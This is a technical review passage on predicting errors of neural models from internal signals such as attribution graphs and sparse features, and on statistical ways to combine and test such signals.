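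CRV's only trained baselines were two probes on the step's average hidden state, which did surprisingly poorly, with AUROCs of about 54% on arithmetic. The network computes its output scores from its last hidden state, so the activations at the last token must contain at least the information behind the energy score's 76.45%. The probes evidently failed to extract it, possibly because the researchers chose which layer to probe using a small validation set, which would contain few failures. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that graphs reveal more than activations do.

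### What the ablation measures

Zhao and colleagues removed one family of statistics at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic:

| Statistics | AUROC | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47% | |
| Without global | 89.62% | 2.85 |
| Without node | 88.31% | 4.16 |
| Without topological | 90.89% | 1.58 |

The full predictor is 42 points above chance, and removing any one family lowers that by at most about 4 points, so any two families contain most of what the third contributes. This is consistent with heavy overlap between the families, but removing one at a time can't measure that overlap.

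The global family includes the output probability and entropy. Without it, the predictor still reaches 89.62%, so its success doesn't depend on having those two scores as inputs. Neither the main text nor the appendix has a classifier trained only on signals that are easy to compute, such as the confidence scores and the length and position of the step. The classifiers compared in the appendix all use the full set of graph statistics. The paper therefore shows that CRV beats each confidence score alone, but doesn't measure how much information the graph adds to the scores combined.

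Performance drops by only 1.58 points without the topological family, which also weakens the case that the shape of the graph reveals errors. Some of the remaining statistics, such as the influence of each node, still require a graph, but others, such as the number of active features and the strength of their activations, could come from the transcoders alone. The ablation doesn't separate these two groups, so much of the performance might be available without building graphs.

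The choice of classifier made a large difference in some cases. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 73.8% on GSM8K, 3.6 points above the boosted trees, which is about half the gap between CRV and the energy score on that dataset. A random forest fell to 61.71% on Boolean problems. Further training of the transcoders on chat data brought no consistent improvement.

### Transfer between kinds of problem

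A predictor trained on one kind of problem usually did badly on the others. These are the AUROCs, with the training data in the rows and the test data in the columns:

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87% | 69.59% | 44.37% |
| Arithmetic | 61.58% | 92.47% | 57.04% |
| GSM8K | 45.77% | 55.11% | 70.17% |
| All three | 65.18% | 90.51% | 70.62% |
| Best baseline | 58.81% | 76.45% | 62.55% |

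Only one of the six transfers, from arithmetic to Boolean problems, beat the best baseline. The predictor trained on arithmetic scored 57.04% on GSM8K, 5.5 points below the energy score, even though GSM8K solutions consist largely of arithmetic. Predictors transferred between Boolean problems and GSM8K did worse than chance in both directions, so a graph statistic that accompanies errors in one task can evidently accompany correct steps in another.

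Training on all three datasets restored performance on arithmetic and GSM8K but not on Boolean problems. One likely reason is that the Boolean training data contains only about 200 wrong steps, compared with about 1,500 in arithmetic, so the trees mostly fit the arithmetic errors. The pooled result shows that one predictor can cover several tasks if it has seen failures from each. It doesn't show how well the predictor would work on a task without labelled failures, a problem that affects every failure predictor.

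When Zhao and colleagues projected the graph statistics onto two dimensions, the wrong steps clustered densely inside the region of the correct ones, while some correct steps lay in an area with hardly any wrong steps. At least in this two-dimensional view, the statistics would therefore be better at confirming that certain steps are correct than at identifying individual errors.

He and colleagues applied the same approach to code, building one graph for each line that Gemma 2 2B wrote in Python, Java and C++. They report that graph statistics predicted correctness better than existing confidence-based methods. The total number of active features differed by about half a standard deviation between correct and incorrect lines. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, that statistic alone would give an AUROC of about 0.64. GPT-4o judged whether each line was correct, so errors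 it missed count as successes. Developers who have test cases can also run the code, which is an unusually strong alternative to predicting errors from graphs.

### Two corrected errors

The graphs can also help researchers find a feature they can change. Given the expression $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$, the model correctly computed $5+9=14$ but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7. CRV flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues found a feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplication and unusually active. When they set it to zero and repeated the step, the model wrote $14+7=21$ and reached the right answer, 147.

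In the second case, $-(5+(4\times 9))$, the model correctly reached 41 but then computed $-1-41=-42$. This time the researchers increased the activation of a multiplication feature, and the model wrote $-1 \times 41 = -41$.

These two cases show that a multiplication feature can affect whether the model multiplies. They are much weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the signatures CRV detects are causally involved in errors. The classifier uses summaries such as averages and counts, while the interventions changed single features that the researchers had selected and interpreted. The paper includes no comparison with randomly chosen features and no test on steps that were already correct. Setting a multiplication feature to zero might well prevent the model from multiplying where it should.

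Zhao and colleagues describe the method as needing far too much compute for routine checking. It requires a transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every reasoning step, so it uses orders of magnitude more compute than confidence scores or probes. They present it as a tool for studying why models fail.

### Features without a graph

Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, predict failures from sparse features alone, which takes much less computation. They fine-tuned MedSAM to outline tumours in medical scans. They count an output as a failure if its Dice coefficient with the true outline is below a threshold. The Dice coefficient measures overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.

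The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder for each of six layers spread across the image encoder. Each autoencoder has 1,536 features, which gives 9,216 signals as input to XGBoost. Features from the two early layers detected failures with an F1 of 44.5%, compared with 50.4% for the two middle layers and 57.6% for the two deep layers. Using all six layers raised the F1 to 63.5%. The layers therefore seem to contain some complementary information, though the full set also has three times as many signals as each pair.

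On PI-CAI, a set of prostate scans, failures had fewer active features and weaker activations than successes. The feature that best matched tumours was strongly active in the paper's example of a success and hardly active in its example of a failure. This suggests a simple way to detect false alarms, which is to look for cases where the model outlines a tumour but its tumour feature is hardly active.

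The stricter test uses Prostate158, a dataset from which the predictor had seen no examples:

| Signal | AUROC on Prostate158 |
|---|---|
| Largest probability | 50.0% |
| Average probability | 52.6% |
| Entropy | 53.1% |
| Energy | 48.0% |
| XGBoost on sparse features | 73.6% |

This transfer is better than CRV's, but it is between two sets of prostate scans with the same task, a much smaller change than from Boolean logic to word problems. The comparison is again between a trained classifier and untrained scores. An AUROC of exactly 50.0% would also result if the largest probability were nearly the same in every scan. The score would then fail because of how the researchers summarised the output, and a different summary of the same probabilities might work.

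An even simpler internal signal might beat the trained classifier, which has thousands of inputs and can learn details of the training scans that don't hold elsewhere. On Prostate158, successes and failures differed by about 1.2 standard deviations in the number of active features and in their average activation. If both groups are roughly normal with equal spread, either statistic alone would have an AUROC of about 80%, compared with XGBoost's 73.6%. The paper doesn't report AUROCs for these statistics, and the distributions may be far from normal, but the comparison is worth running.

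Ma and colleagues' supplement contains a better baseline, test-time augmentation. It runs the model on six altered copies of a scan, such as mirrored or slightly brighter ones, and uses how much the resulting outlines differ as the failure score. On PI-CAI its F1 was 0.592, compared with 0.635 for the sparse features. This gap is much smaller than the one on Prostate158, and smaller than the variation between autoencoder settings, which gave F1 scores from 0.574 to 0.635. But the sparse features clearly take less computing time. The autoencoders add 3.7% to the time for each image and the full predictor adds about 40%, while test-time augmentation needs six complete runs.

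Ma and colleagues also tested the tumour feature with controls. Amplifying it reduced the average Dice coefficient by 0.173, because the model outlined more tissue that was not tumour. Amplifying a randomly chosen feature raised the coefficient by 0.035, and passing the activations through the autoencoder unchanged raised it by 0.013. These controls strengthen the evidence that the tumour feature affects the output, though one random feature is a small control group. The experiment doesn't show that low activation of the tumour feature caused the original failures.

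### Graphs between tokens

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, study models that answer from retrieved documents. They keep the graph's structure as an input to the classifier. They use transcoders to build attribution graphs for answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct, then merge all features at the same token into one node, so that each edge measures how much one token influenced another. They compare six statistics: the longest directed path, the average number of edges per node, the density, two measures of how groups of three nodes are connected, and the highest PageRank, a score for how much influence flows into one node.

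On three sets of questions that require several facts, correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and less concentration on a single node. Guo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model combined information from several places. Text length is a simpler possibility that they don't rule out. For a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges,

$$\text{average degree} = \frac{2m}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{density} = \frac{m}{n(n-1)}$$

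so $n = 1 + \text{average degree}/(2 \times \text{density})$. A classifier that reads both statistics can therefore recover the number of nodes, which depends on how many tokens the question, documents and answer contain. If the model writes longer or shorter answers when it fails, part of the graph's predictive power could come from this number.

The failure predictor is a graph transformer, a network that updates each node using its neighbours and then all other nodes. It also takes the six statistics for the whole graph as input. For each question set, Guo and colleagues used 500 answers for training and validation and 500 for testing, with half of each group wrong. The predictor's accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than a baseline in which the base model judges its own answer.

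That baseline counts an answer as correct whenever the base model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". If "Yes" nearly always has the higher probability, the baseline would score about 50% on a balanced test, even if the probability of "Yes" was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Choosing a better threshold on the training answers would fix this, and AUROC would avoid the problem because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

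Guo and colleagues then changed the model's attention to strengthen the influence of the question and weaken the early influence of the documents. On 667 questions with both helpful and distracting documents, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This average improvement supports their explanation of why some answers are wrong, but it doesn't identify which ones are.

### Whether failures form recognisable types

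If failures fell into a few structural types, a predictor could learn to recognise each type in new tasks. Tan and colleagues looked for such types in the graphs of 23 failures on instruction following, mathematics and coding. Their graphs trace influence between whole hidden states instead of transcoder features, which makes long inputs manageable but loses detail.

For each failure, the researchers recorded how the preference for the wrong token built up over the layers, and grouped the resulting curves into three clusters. They then grouped the same failures by whether this preference came from the current position, the first token or the rest of the context. The two groupings agreed no better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of −0.004 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers conclude that the failures form no cleanly separable clusters.

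The study has only 23 failures, with three in the smallest cluster, so it could easily miss real types of failure. It also includes no correct answers for comparison. Failures could differ from successes without falling into distinct types, so the result doesn't contradict CRV. The result is consistent with CRV's poor transfer, since a predictor can't rely on a shared structure if failures look different from task to task.

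Across the 23 failures, the largest changes in where the preference came from were typically in the last third of the network's 28 layers. Without the same measurement on correct answers, we can't tell whether this pattern is specific to failures or occurs whenever the model selects a token.

Mathematical errors were the hardest to explain with these graphs. In one case, after writing that $1.0175^{20}$ was about 1.4, Qwen3 0.6B added the digit "0" instead of the correct "1". Neither the word attributions nor the graph showed why. Tan and colleagues suggest that tracing such numerical errors requires examining individual neurons, because their graphs sum all the activations at each token and layer.

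## Combining the signals into one score

A failure predictor's gain from combining signals depends on how well each signal separates failures from successes and how much random variation the signals share. The usual methods range from a plain sum to a recurrent network, and they differ in how much they learn about these two properties from labelled failures.

### How overlap limits the gain

Suppose a signal is normally distributed among successes and among failures, with the same spread but different means. Its separation $d$ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, state the resulting AUROC for signals read from attention heads:

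$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares a random failure with a random success, and the difference between two independent draws has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of a single draw. A signal with $d = 1$ has an AUROC of 0.760.

Now add a second signal with $d = 1$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two among outputs of the same class (only failures, or only successes). The means of the sum are 2 apart and its variance is $2 + 2r$, so its squared separation is

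$$D^2 = \frac{2^2}{2+2r} = \frac{2}{1+r}$$

For $k$ such signals, the same calculation gives $D^2 = k/(1+(k-1)r)$, which approaches $1/r$ as $k$ grows. These are the AUROCs:

| Correlation $r$ | One signal | Two | Ten | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.841 | 0.987 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.909 | 0.943 |
| 0.5 | 0.760 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.841 |
| 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.772 |

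At $r = 0.5$, no number of signals can do better than two independent ones, and at $r = 0.9$ even a second signal is hardly worth computing.

The builder has to measure $r$ within each class, because two signals that both predict failure can correlate over all outputs even if they are uncorrelated within each class. For example, if half of all outputs fail, two such signals with $d = 1$ have a correlation of 0.2 over all outputs.

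For two signals of different strength, the best weights give

$$D^2 = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2r\,d_1 d_2}{1-r^2}$$

By this formula, a signal that is useless alone can still improve the combined score. If $d_1 = 1$, $d_2 = 0$ and $r = 0.8$, adding the second signal raises $D^2$ from 1 to 2.78 and AUROC from 0.760 to 0.881. Attribution entropy and question length could behave like this. Entropy grows with the number of words, so if length has nothing to do with failure, subtracting 0.8 times the length removes variation unrelated to failure from the entropy. Adding the two with equal weights would increase that variation and lower the AUROC to 0.645.

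### Sums of standardised signals

The simplest combination puts all signals on the same scale and adds them up:

$$g = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\frac{s_j - m_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ come from past outputs, which need no labels. The sign $a_j$ is $+1$ if high values of the signal should indicate failure and $-1$ if low values should. The builder can take the signs from theory, so this method can work without labelled failures.

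Equal weights go wrong when the signals differ in strength. Adding a weaker signal helps only if

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1} > \sqrt{2+2r} - 1$$

If the stronger signal has an AUROC of 0.760, an uncorrelated second signal needs an AUROC of at least 0.615 to be worth adding. If the correlation between the two is $r = 0.5$, the second needs at least 0.698. Near-copies can also skew the score, because if three of four equally weighted signals measure nearly the same thing, that thing gets three quarters of the weight.

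An early success came from machine translation. Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, combined existing detectors of hallucinated translations without using labels. On LfaN-Hall, a set of 3,415 German–English translations of which about 8% are hallucinations, they had six scores. Three came from external models such as LaBSE, which compares the meaning of the two sentences. The other three came from the translation model itself: its output probability, its attention maps, and how much the source sentence contributed to the translation. A second set, HalOmi, covers ten translation directions, and about 35% of its translations are hallucinations. These are the AUROCs in percent:

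| Method | LfaN-Hall | HalOmi |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector (LaBSE) | 91.72 | 88.77 |
| Sum of rescaled scores | 94.12 | 91.18 |
| Largest rescaled score | 91.60 | 80.67 |
| Isolation forest | 92.84 | 76.25 |

An isolation forest splits the data at random and scores each case by how few splits it takes to isolate it. It therefore measures how unusual a combination of scores is, not whether the scores indicate failure. It may also have had too little data on HalOmi, where only about 300 translations were available for fitting, compared with 100,000 for LfaN-Hall. The sum's performance levelled off at about 1,000 translations.

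On LfaN-Hall, the gains from combining more detectors shrink as the derivation predicts. The best pair, chosen in hindsight, had an AUROC of 93.32%, the best three 94.11% and the best four 94.45%, slightly more than all six. If the six scores were normal and independent within each class, their equally weighted sum would have reached about 99%. An average correlation of 0.3 would explain the shortfall. This estimate is rough, partly because the formula printed in the paper multiplies each rescaled score by its raw value before adding, so the method isn't quite a plain sum.

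On HalOmi, the combination's advantage also depends on the metric. At a threshold that catches 90% of hallucinations, the combination wrongly flagged 28.85% of good translations, compared with 34.96% for LaBSE. But the translation model's own output probability, which requires no extra computation, did about as well, at 28.86%.

**Weak signals in a sum.** Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, had signals that barely correlate and still found no consistent gain. The main signal measures whether a vision-language model uses the part of the image the question asks about. Zhang blurs that part and computes how far the probabilities of the next token move:

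$$\text{VSI} = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{p'_v}$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ with the original image and $p'_v$ with the blurred one. A value near zero means that the blurring made no difference, which should be a bad sign. On POPE, the benchmark about objects in pictures, the correlation between this signal and the model's stated confidence was between −0.08 and +0.05 for all six models.

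Zhang then compared the signals on 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest output probability was the best signal in 10 of them, a sum of standardised signals in 7, and the blurring signal alone in 1. Low correlation between the signals couldn't help much because the blurring signal was usually weak, with AUROCs mostly between 0.45 and 0.60. For LLaVA-NeXT on POPE, output probability had an AUROC of 0.853 and the blurring signal 0.541. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the best possible weights would raise the AUROC to 0.854, while equal weights would lower it to about 0.79.

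The sum did help where output probability was close to useless. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMVP, a benchmark of simple visual details, the largest probability had an AUROC of 0.496, and the sum of two blurring signals (one for the relevant region, one for the whole image) reached 0.676. The count of 7 probably overstates how well the sums did, since Zhang tried several and counted whichever did best in each case. Some comparisons also use very few answers. One has 81, about 21 of them wrong, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.15.

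**Products.** Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, multiply two signals instead of adding them:

$$\text{GLU} = (1 + \tilde{S})\,\bar{R}$$

The local signal $\bar{R}$ measures the model's uncertainty at its least certain tokens, written as a negative number so that lower means less certain. The global signal $\tilde{S}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how many directions the hidden states take while the model writes. It is near 0 if they all point the same way and near 1 if they spread evenly over as many directions as there are tokens.

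Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.676 for the product, 0.655 for the average log-probability of the tokens, and 0.621 for the sum $\tilde{S} + \bar{R}$. Medina and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from multiplication. But their sum adds signals that point in opposite directions. Suppose one answer has $\bar{R} = -0.5$ and $\tilde{S} = 0.2$, and a second has $\bar{R} = -0.8$ and $\tilde{S} = 0.6$. The second answer is less reliable according to both signals, and also according to the product (−1.28 against −0.6). But its sum is higher (−0.2 against −0.3), which ranks it as more reliable. A sum with matching signs and scales would be a fairer comparison, and it might well perform similarly to the product, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum.

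Two other results in the paper suggest that the combination adds little. When Medina and colleagues used an older local signal, LogTokU, in the product, the mean AUROC was 0.574, the same as for LogTokU alone. The final version's higher score may therefore come mostly from its better local signal, which they don't test alone. They also report that the product has the best AUROC in 13 of 18 cases, but they compare it with only two other methods. In the appendix, which adds log-probability and the model's rating of its own answer to the comparison, the product is best or tied for best in 9 cases.

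The product is also badly suited to its purpose of catching confident wrong answers. The factor $1 + \tilde{S}$ can at most double the local signal, so an answer with a local uncertainty of 0.05 can rise only to 0.10, still far below an ordinary answer at 0.5.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression learns one weight per signal from labelled cases:

$$\log\frac{P(z=1)}{P(z=0)} = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} b_j s_j$$

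If the signals are normally distributed with the same spread and correlations in both classes, this equation is exactly right, and with enough data the weights converge on the best possible ones. The regression can give a weak signal a small weight, reverse a signal that runs opposite to the expected direction, and subtract shared noise, as in the example with question length. Unlike a sum, it also returns a probability.

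Learning the weights costs accuracy when failures are scarce. Suppose the signals together have a true separation $D$, the builder has $n_f$ labelled failures and many more successes, and only the differences between the class means have to be estimated. Each estimated difference then has an error variance of about $1/n_f$. These errors tilt the weights in up to $k$ directions, so the separation on new data is about

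$$D_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{D^2}{\sqrt{D^2 + k/n_f}}$$

For signals that could reach an AUROC of 0.84 with perfect weights, this gives:

| Number of signals | 20 failures | 100 failures | 500 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Every row of the table contains the same total information about failure. The losses are larger in practice because the builder must also estimate the correlations between signals. A penalty on large weights reduces these losses, especially when signals nearly duplicate each other. Without the penalty, a regression on few cases can give one such signal a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight. The losses in the table may partly explain why the combined classifier by Snyder and colleagues, which had thousands of inputs, did worse than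 layer activations alone.

Potraghloo, Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, kept to four signals. They use a sampler that extends 32 solutions to a mathematics problem in parallel, regularly dropping unlikely ones and copying likely ones. Their new signal adds up, over all steps, the entropy of order 1/2 of the next-token probabilities:

$$h_{1/2} = 2\log\sum_v \sqrt{p_v}$$

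At each step, the method averages $\sum_v \sqrt{p_v}$ over the parallel solutions before taking the logarithm. This version of entropy is more sensitive than ordinary entropy to small probabilities on alternative tokens. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47 nats, compared with 0.33 for ordinary entropy. Both are 0.69 for an even split.

The new signal alone had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.844 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems. A logistic regression that combined it with the log-probability of the answer, the mean token entropy and the agreement among the 32 solutions reached 0.878. The model failed on about 121 problems, or about 30 for each of the four signals, so learning the weights should add little error.

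Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the new signal. Potraghloo and colleagues report that adding it to the other three raised the AUROC by 0.001 to 0.023 in eight combinations of model and dataset, including this one. The three older signals together must therefore have reached at least 0.855, which is more than the new signal alone, although the best of them reached only 0.805 by itself. Someone who already runs the sampler can compute all four signals without generating more answers, but a user who would otherwise generate one answer has to generate 32.

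Learning the sign of each signal's weight matters in the same data. For Llama 3.1 8B, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.390 on these problems, so high entropy tended to go with correct answers. A sum that treats high entropy as evidence of error would count it against the answers most likely to be right, while a regression would learn the opposite sign. In Zhang's study, learning the weights gained 0.01 to 0.03 over equal weights in most cases.

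Learned weights can perform worse on new data. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on attention-head activations, recorded while a model judged its own answer to a mathematics problem. For all three models they tested, the classifier had a lower AUROC on each of two problem sets when it was trained on the other set than when it was trained on the same one. The model's numerical precision and the maximum answer length also differed between the sets, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

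### Random forests and boosted trees

Logistic regression assumes that a signal changes the log-odds of failure by the same amount whatever the other signals are. These invented failure rates break that assumption:

| | Model uses the image | Model ignores the image |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 2% | 20% |
| Low confidence | 30% | 32% |

Ignoring the image makes failure ten times as likely when the model is confident but makes almost no difference when it isn't. A decision tree can fit this pattern by splitting first on confidence and then, among the confident answers, on whether the model used the image. Each final group, or leaf, returns the share of its training cases that failed.

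A random forest trains $B$ trees on random samples of the cases and signals and averages them. Boosting instead fits each new tree $T_m$ to the errors of the sum so far:

$$g_{\text{forest}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} T_b(s) \qquad\qquad g_m = g_{m-1} + \eta\,T_m(s)$$

The small number $\eta$ limits how much each new tree can change the score. The scale of the signals affects neither method.

However, trees need more data. A tree with three levels of splits has eight leaves, so 60 failures leave fewer than eight per leaf on average, and the failure rates in the leaves are mostly noise. Averaging many trees reduces this noise but can't remove it. Tree predictions also stay constant beyond the range of the training data. If the highest entropy in training was 3 nats, a tree scores an output with 6 nats as if it had 3.

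The evidence that trees work better than regression is mixed. Ye and Durrett's forest on word attributions worked with 500 labelled answers, but their main results didn't compare it with a regression. Zhao and colleagues used attribution graphs for school mathematics, and their logistic regression beat their boosted trees on data with nearly 600 wrong steps. A builder who suspects a specific interaction, such as between confidence and use of the image, can add the product of the two signals to a logistic regression instead of using trees. This adds only one weight to the regression.

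### Recurrent networks over time

Some failures develop over many steps. A robot arm that pauses briefly may be working normally, but one that stays still for a minute has probably frozen. A predictor that reads only the current value of a signal can't tell these apart. A recurrent network can, because it updates a memory $h_t$ at each step. One common type, the GRU (gated recurrent unit), uses

$$h_t = (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

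where $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new memory, computed from the current signal and the old memory. The gate $u_t$, with learned values between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to replace, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A small network then turns $h_t$ into a failure probability.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, tested this on robots whose control models take camera images and an instruction as input and return movements. They computed eight signals over a sliding window of recent steps. Some are entropies, such as how varied the robot's actions are. The others are measures of mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another, such as one action about the next. They trained a separate predictor for each signal and averaged the results over nine combinations of model and task. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught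 and the share of successes passed, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Predictor | Worst signal | Best signal |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the current value | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| GRU on the sequence | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Modelling time halved the gap between the best and worst signals, mostly by improving the worst. The best signal improved by only 0.02.

The GRU also failed badly on some tasks. On one simulated insertion task, the balanced accuracy of action entropy fell from 0.80 with logistic regression to 0.50 with the GRU in all three training runs, the 0.50 being what a network would score if it always made the same prediction. The labels are a likely weak point, because Yang and colleagues can't say exactly when a failure begins and so label every step of an attempt with its final outcome. An attempt with 500 steps therefore supplies 500 training examples but only one independent label, and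 the real-robot tasks had only 60 to 120 attempts each.

To combine signals, they train one GRU per signal and average the failure probabilities. They use only three of the eight: action entropy, the mutual information between consecutive actions, and that between actions and the resulting changes in what the robot observes. The table compares balanced accuracy on familiar data with the average over two transfers, one to a different control model and one from simulation to a real robot:

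| Signals | Familiar data | After transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Consecutive actions | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Actions and observed changes | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All eight | 0.87 | 0.74 |

On familiar data, the combination is hardly better than action entropy alone, and using three signals has no advantage over using eight. After transfer, both combining signals and choosing three over eight matter a lot, which testing only on familiar data would not show.

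Yang and colleagues attribute the drop with eight signals to overfitting by the other five, but equal weighting could also explain it. Four of the eight signals correlate at 0.95 or more, so half the weight in the average goes to what is nearly a single measurement. The only one of these four in the table reached just 0.67 after transfer.

The average of 0.87 could be somewhat optimistic. A search over all 255 subsets picked the same three signals, and the main text doesn't specify whether that search used separate data. The average also leaves out a transfer to a different environment, where the three signals reached 0.70.

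### Choosing a method

Without labelled failures, a sum of two to four standardised signals is the only option here that needs no training. The signals should come from different sources and be of similar strength, like the translation detectors that Himmi and colleagues combined. Labelling some cases is still worthwhile, to compare the sum with output confidence alone, which won 10 of Zhang's 18 comparisons.

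**With a few dozen to a few hundred failures**, logistic regression is the best default. The approximation above suggests having at least ten failures per signal, so that learning the weights lowers AUROC by less than 0.01 in the example. The regression by Potraghloo and colleagues had about three times as many failures per signal. With 40 failures, the builder should pick four signals in advance instead of using the regression to select from 100.

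**With several hundred failures or more**, boosted trees are worth trying alongside the regression, using the same signals and data split. Trees won't necessarily do better even then, as Zhao and colleagues' result with nearly 600 wrong steps shows. A GRU is suitable only for signals that form a sequence, and its sample size is the number of labelled attempts, not the number of steps. If a regression on the current value already does well, as it did for action entropy, the GRU may add little or make predictions worse.

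**If the base model or the data will change**, a short list of signals is safer than a long one, as the transfer results for robots suggest. A sum has no learned weights to go out of date, but the sign given to each signal can become wrong. On mathematics questions with images, Zhang's blurring signal had an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 0.29 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the same sign would help with one model and hurt with the other. About 50 labelled failures and several hundred successes from the new setting are enough to estimate an AUROC to within roughly ±0.09 and so detect a reversal of that size.

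## Testing whether a signal adds information or repeats another

A new signal improves a failure predictor only if the failure rate varies with the new signal among cases where the existing signals are equal. Some signals can be ruled out without collecting data because their formulas give the same numbers as an existing signal's.

### Duplicates by construction

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several attribution methods that look different but coincide under stated conditions:

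- KernelSHAP, the weighted regression behind SHAP, gives the exact Shapley values in expectation. A Shapley value is what a feature adds to the output, averaged over all orders in which the features could be added.
- DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the layers, approaches integrated gradients as these differences become small.
- One version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε), which distributes the output score backwards through the network, matches the gradient multiplied by the input in ReLU networks without bias terms.

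In such a network, integrated gradients gives these values too. Doubling the input doubles the output score, so the gradient is the same at every point $\alpha x$ between an all-zero baseline and the input $x$. The integral then reduces to a single gradient:

$$A_i = x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A predictor that used all three methods here would get the same signal three times. Most real networks have bias terms, so the methods' attributions will differ somewhat, but they will probably still overlap heavily.

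A signal that needs many model runs can also duplicate one that needs only a single run. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, ran a model 40 times with different attention heads switched off and averaged the output probabilities. The entropy of this average had a rank correlation of 0.967 to 0.995 with the entropy from one ordinary run.

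### Disagreement is not independent evidence

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often met such disagreements. One of the measures they propose is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

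$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Two explanation methods can disagree without providing independent information about failure. Suppose two columns of a table always contain the same value, and the model uses only the first. One version of SHAP replaces missing columns with typical values and gives the first column all the credit. Another version estimates missing columns from those present and gives each column half. Anyone who knows that the columns are identical can calculate one explanation from the other, so the second adds no information about failure.

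Disagreement between methods can also disappear when the builder turns their attributions into signals. If two methods divide the attribution into the same shares but assign them to words differently, with one putting half on "Amazon" and the other putting half on "founded", their feature agreement for $k = 1$ is zero but their attribution entropies are identical.

Nor is disagreement itself necessarily a sign of failure. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the saliency maps of three networks changed when they fine-tuned the networks on chest X-rays. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after. An overlap of 1 means that the highlighted region did not change:

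| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

In Elangovan and Ting's study, InceptionV3 looks the most stable with one saliency method and DenseNet201 with the other, although every prediction was right. They excluded failures on purpose, so the study does not show whether methods disagree more when a network is wrong. A builder could use the amount of disagreement as a signal, but would have to test it on labelled cases like any other signal.

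### A worked table

Suppose the base model produces 1,000 outputs, 400 with low confidence and 600 with high confidence. A second signal, $B$, flags 320 of the low-confidence outputs and 60 of the high-confidence ones. The table gives two possible sets of failures:

| | Outputs | Failures if $B$ is redundant | Failures if $B$ adds information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, flagged | 320 | 128 (40%) | 128 (40%) |
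| Low confidence, not flagged | 80 | 32 (40%) | 32 (40%) |
| High confidence, flagged | 60 | 6 (10%) | 30 (50%) |
| High confidence, not flagged | 540 | 54 (10%) | 30 (5.6%) |

In the redundant case, $B$ predicts failure only because it mostly flags low-confidence outputs. $B$ alone has an AUROC of 0.65, and 35% of the 380 outputs it flags are failures, compared with 14% of the others. But 40% of low-confidence outputs and 10% of high-confidence outputs fail whether or not $B$ flags them, so adding $B$ to confidence leaves the AUROC at 0.71.

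In the informative case, each confidence level has the same number of failures as before, so the AUROC of confidence is still 0.71. But the 60 confident outputs that $B$ flags now contain half of the confident failures. Ranking the groups by their failure rates raises the AUROC to 0.77.

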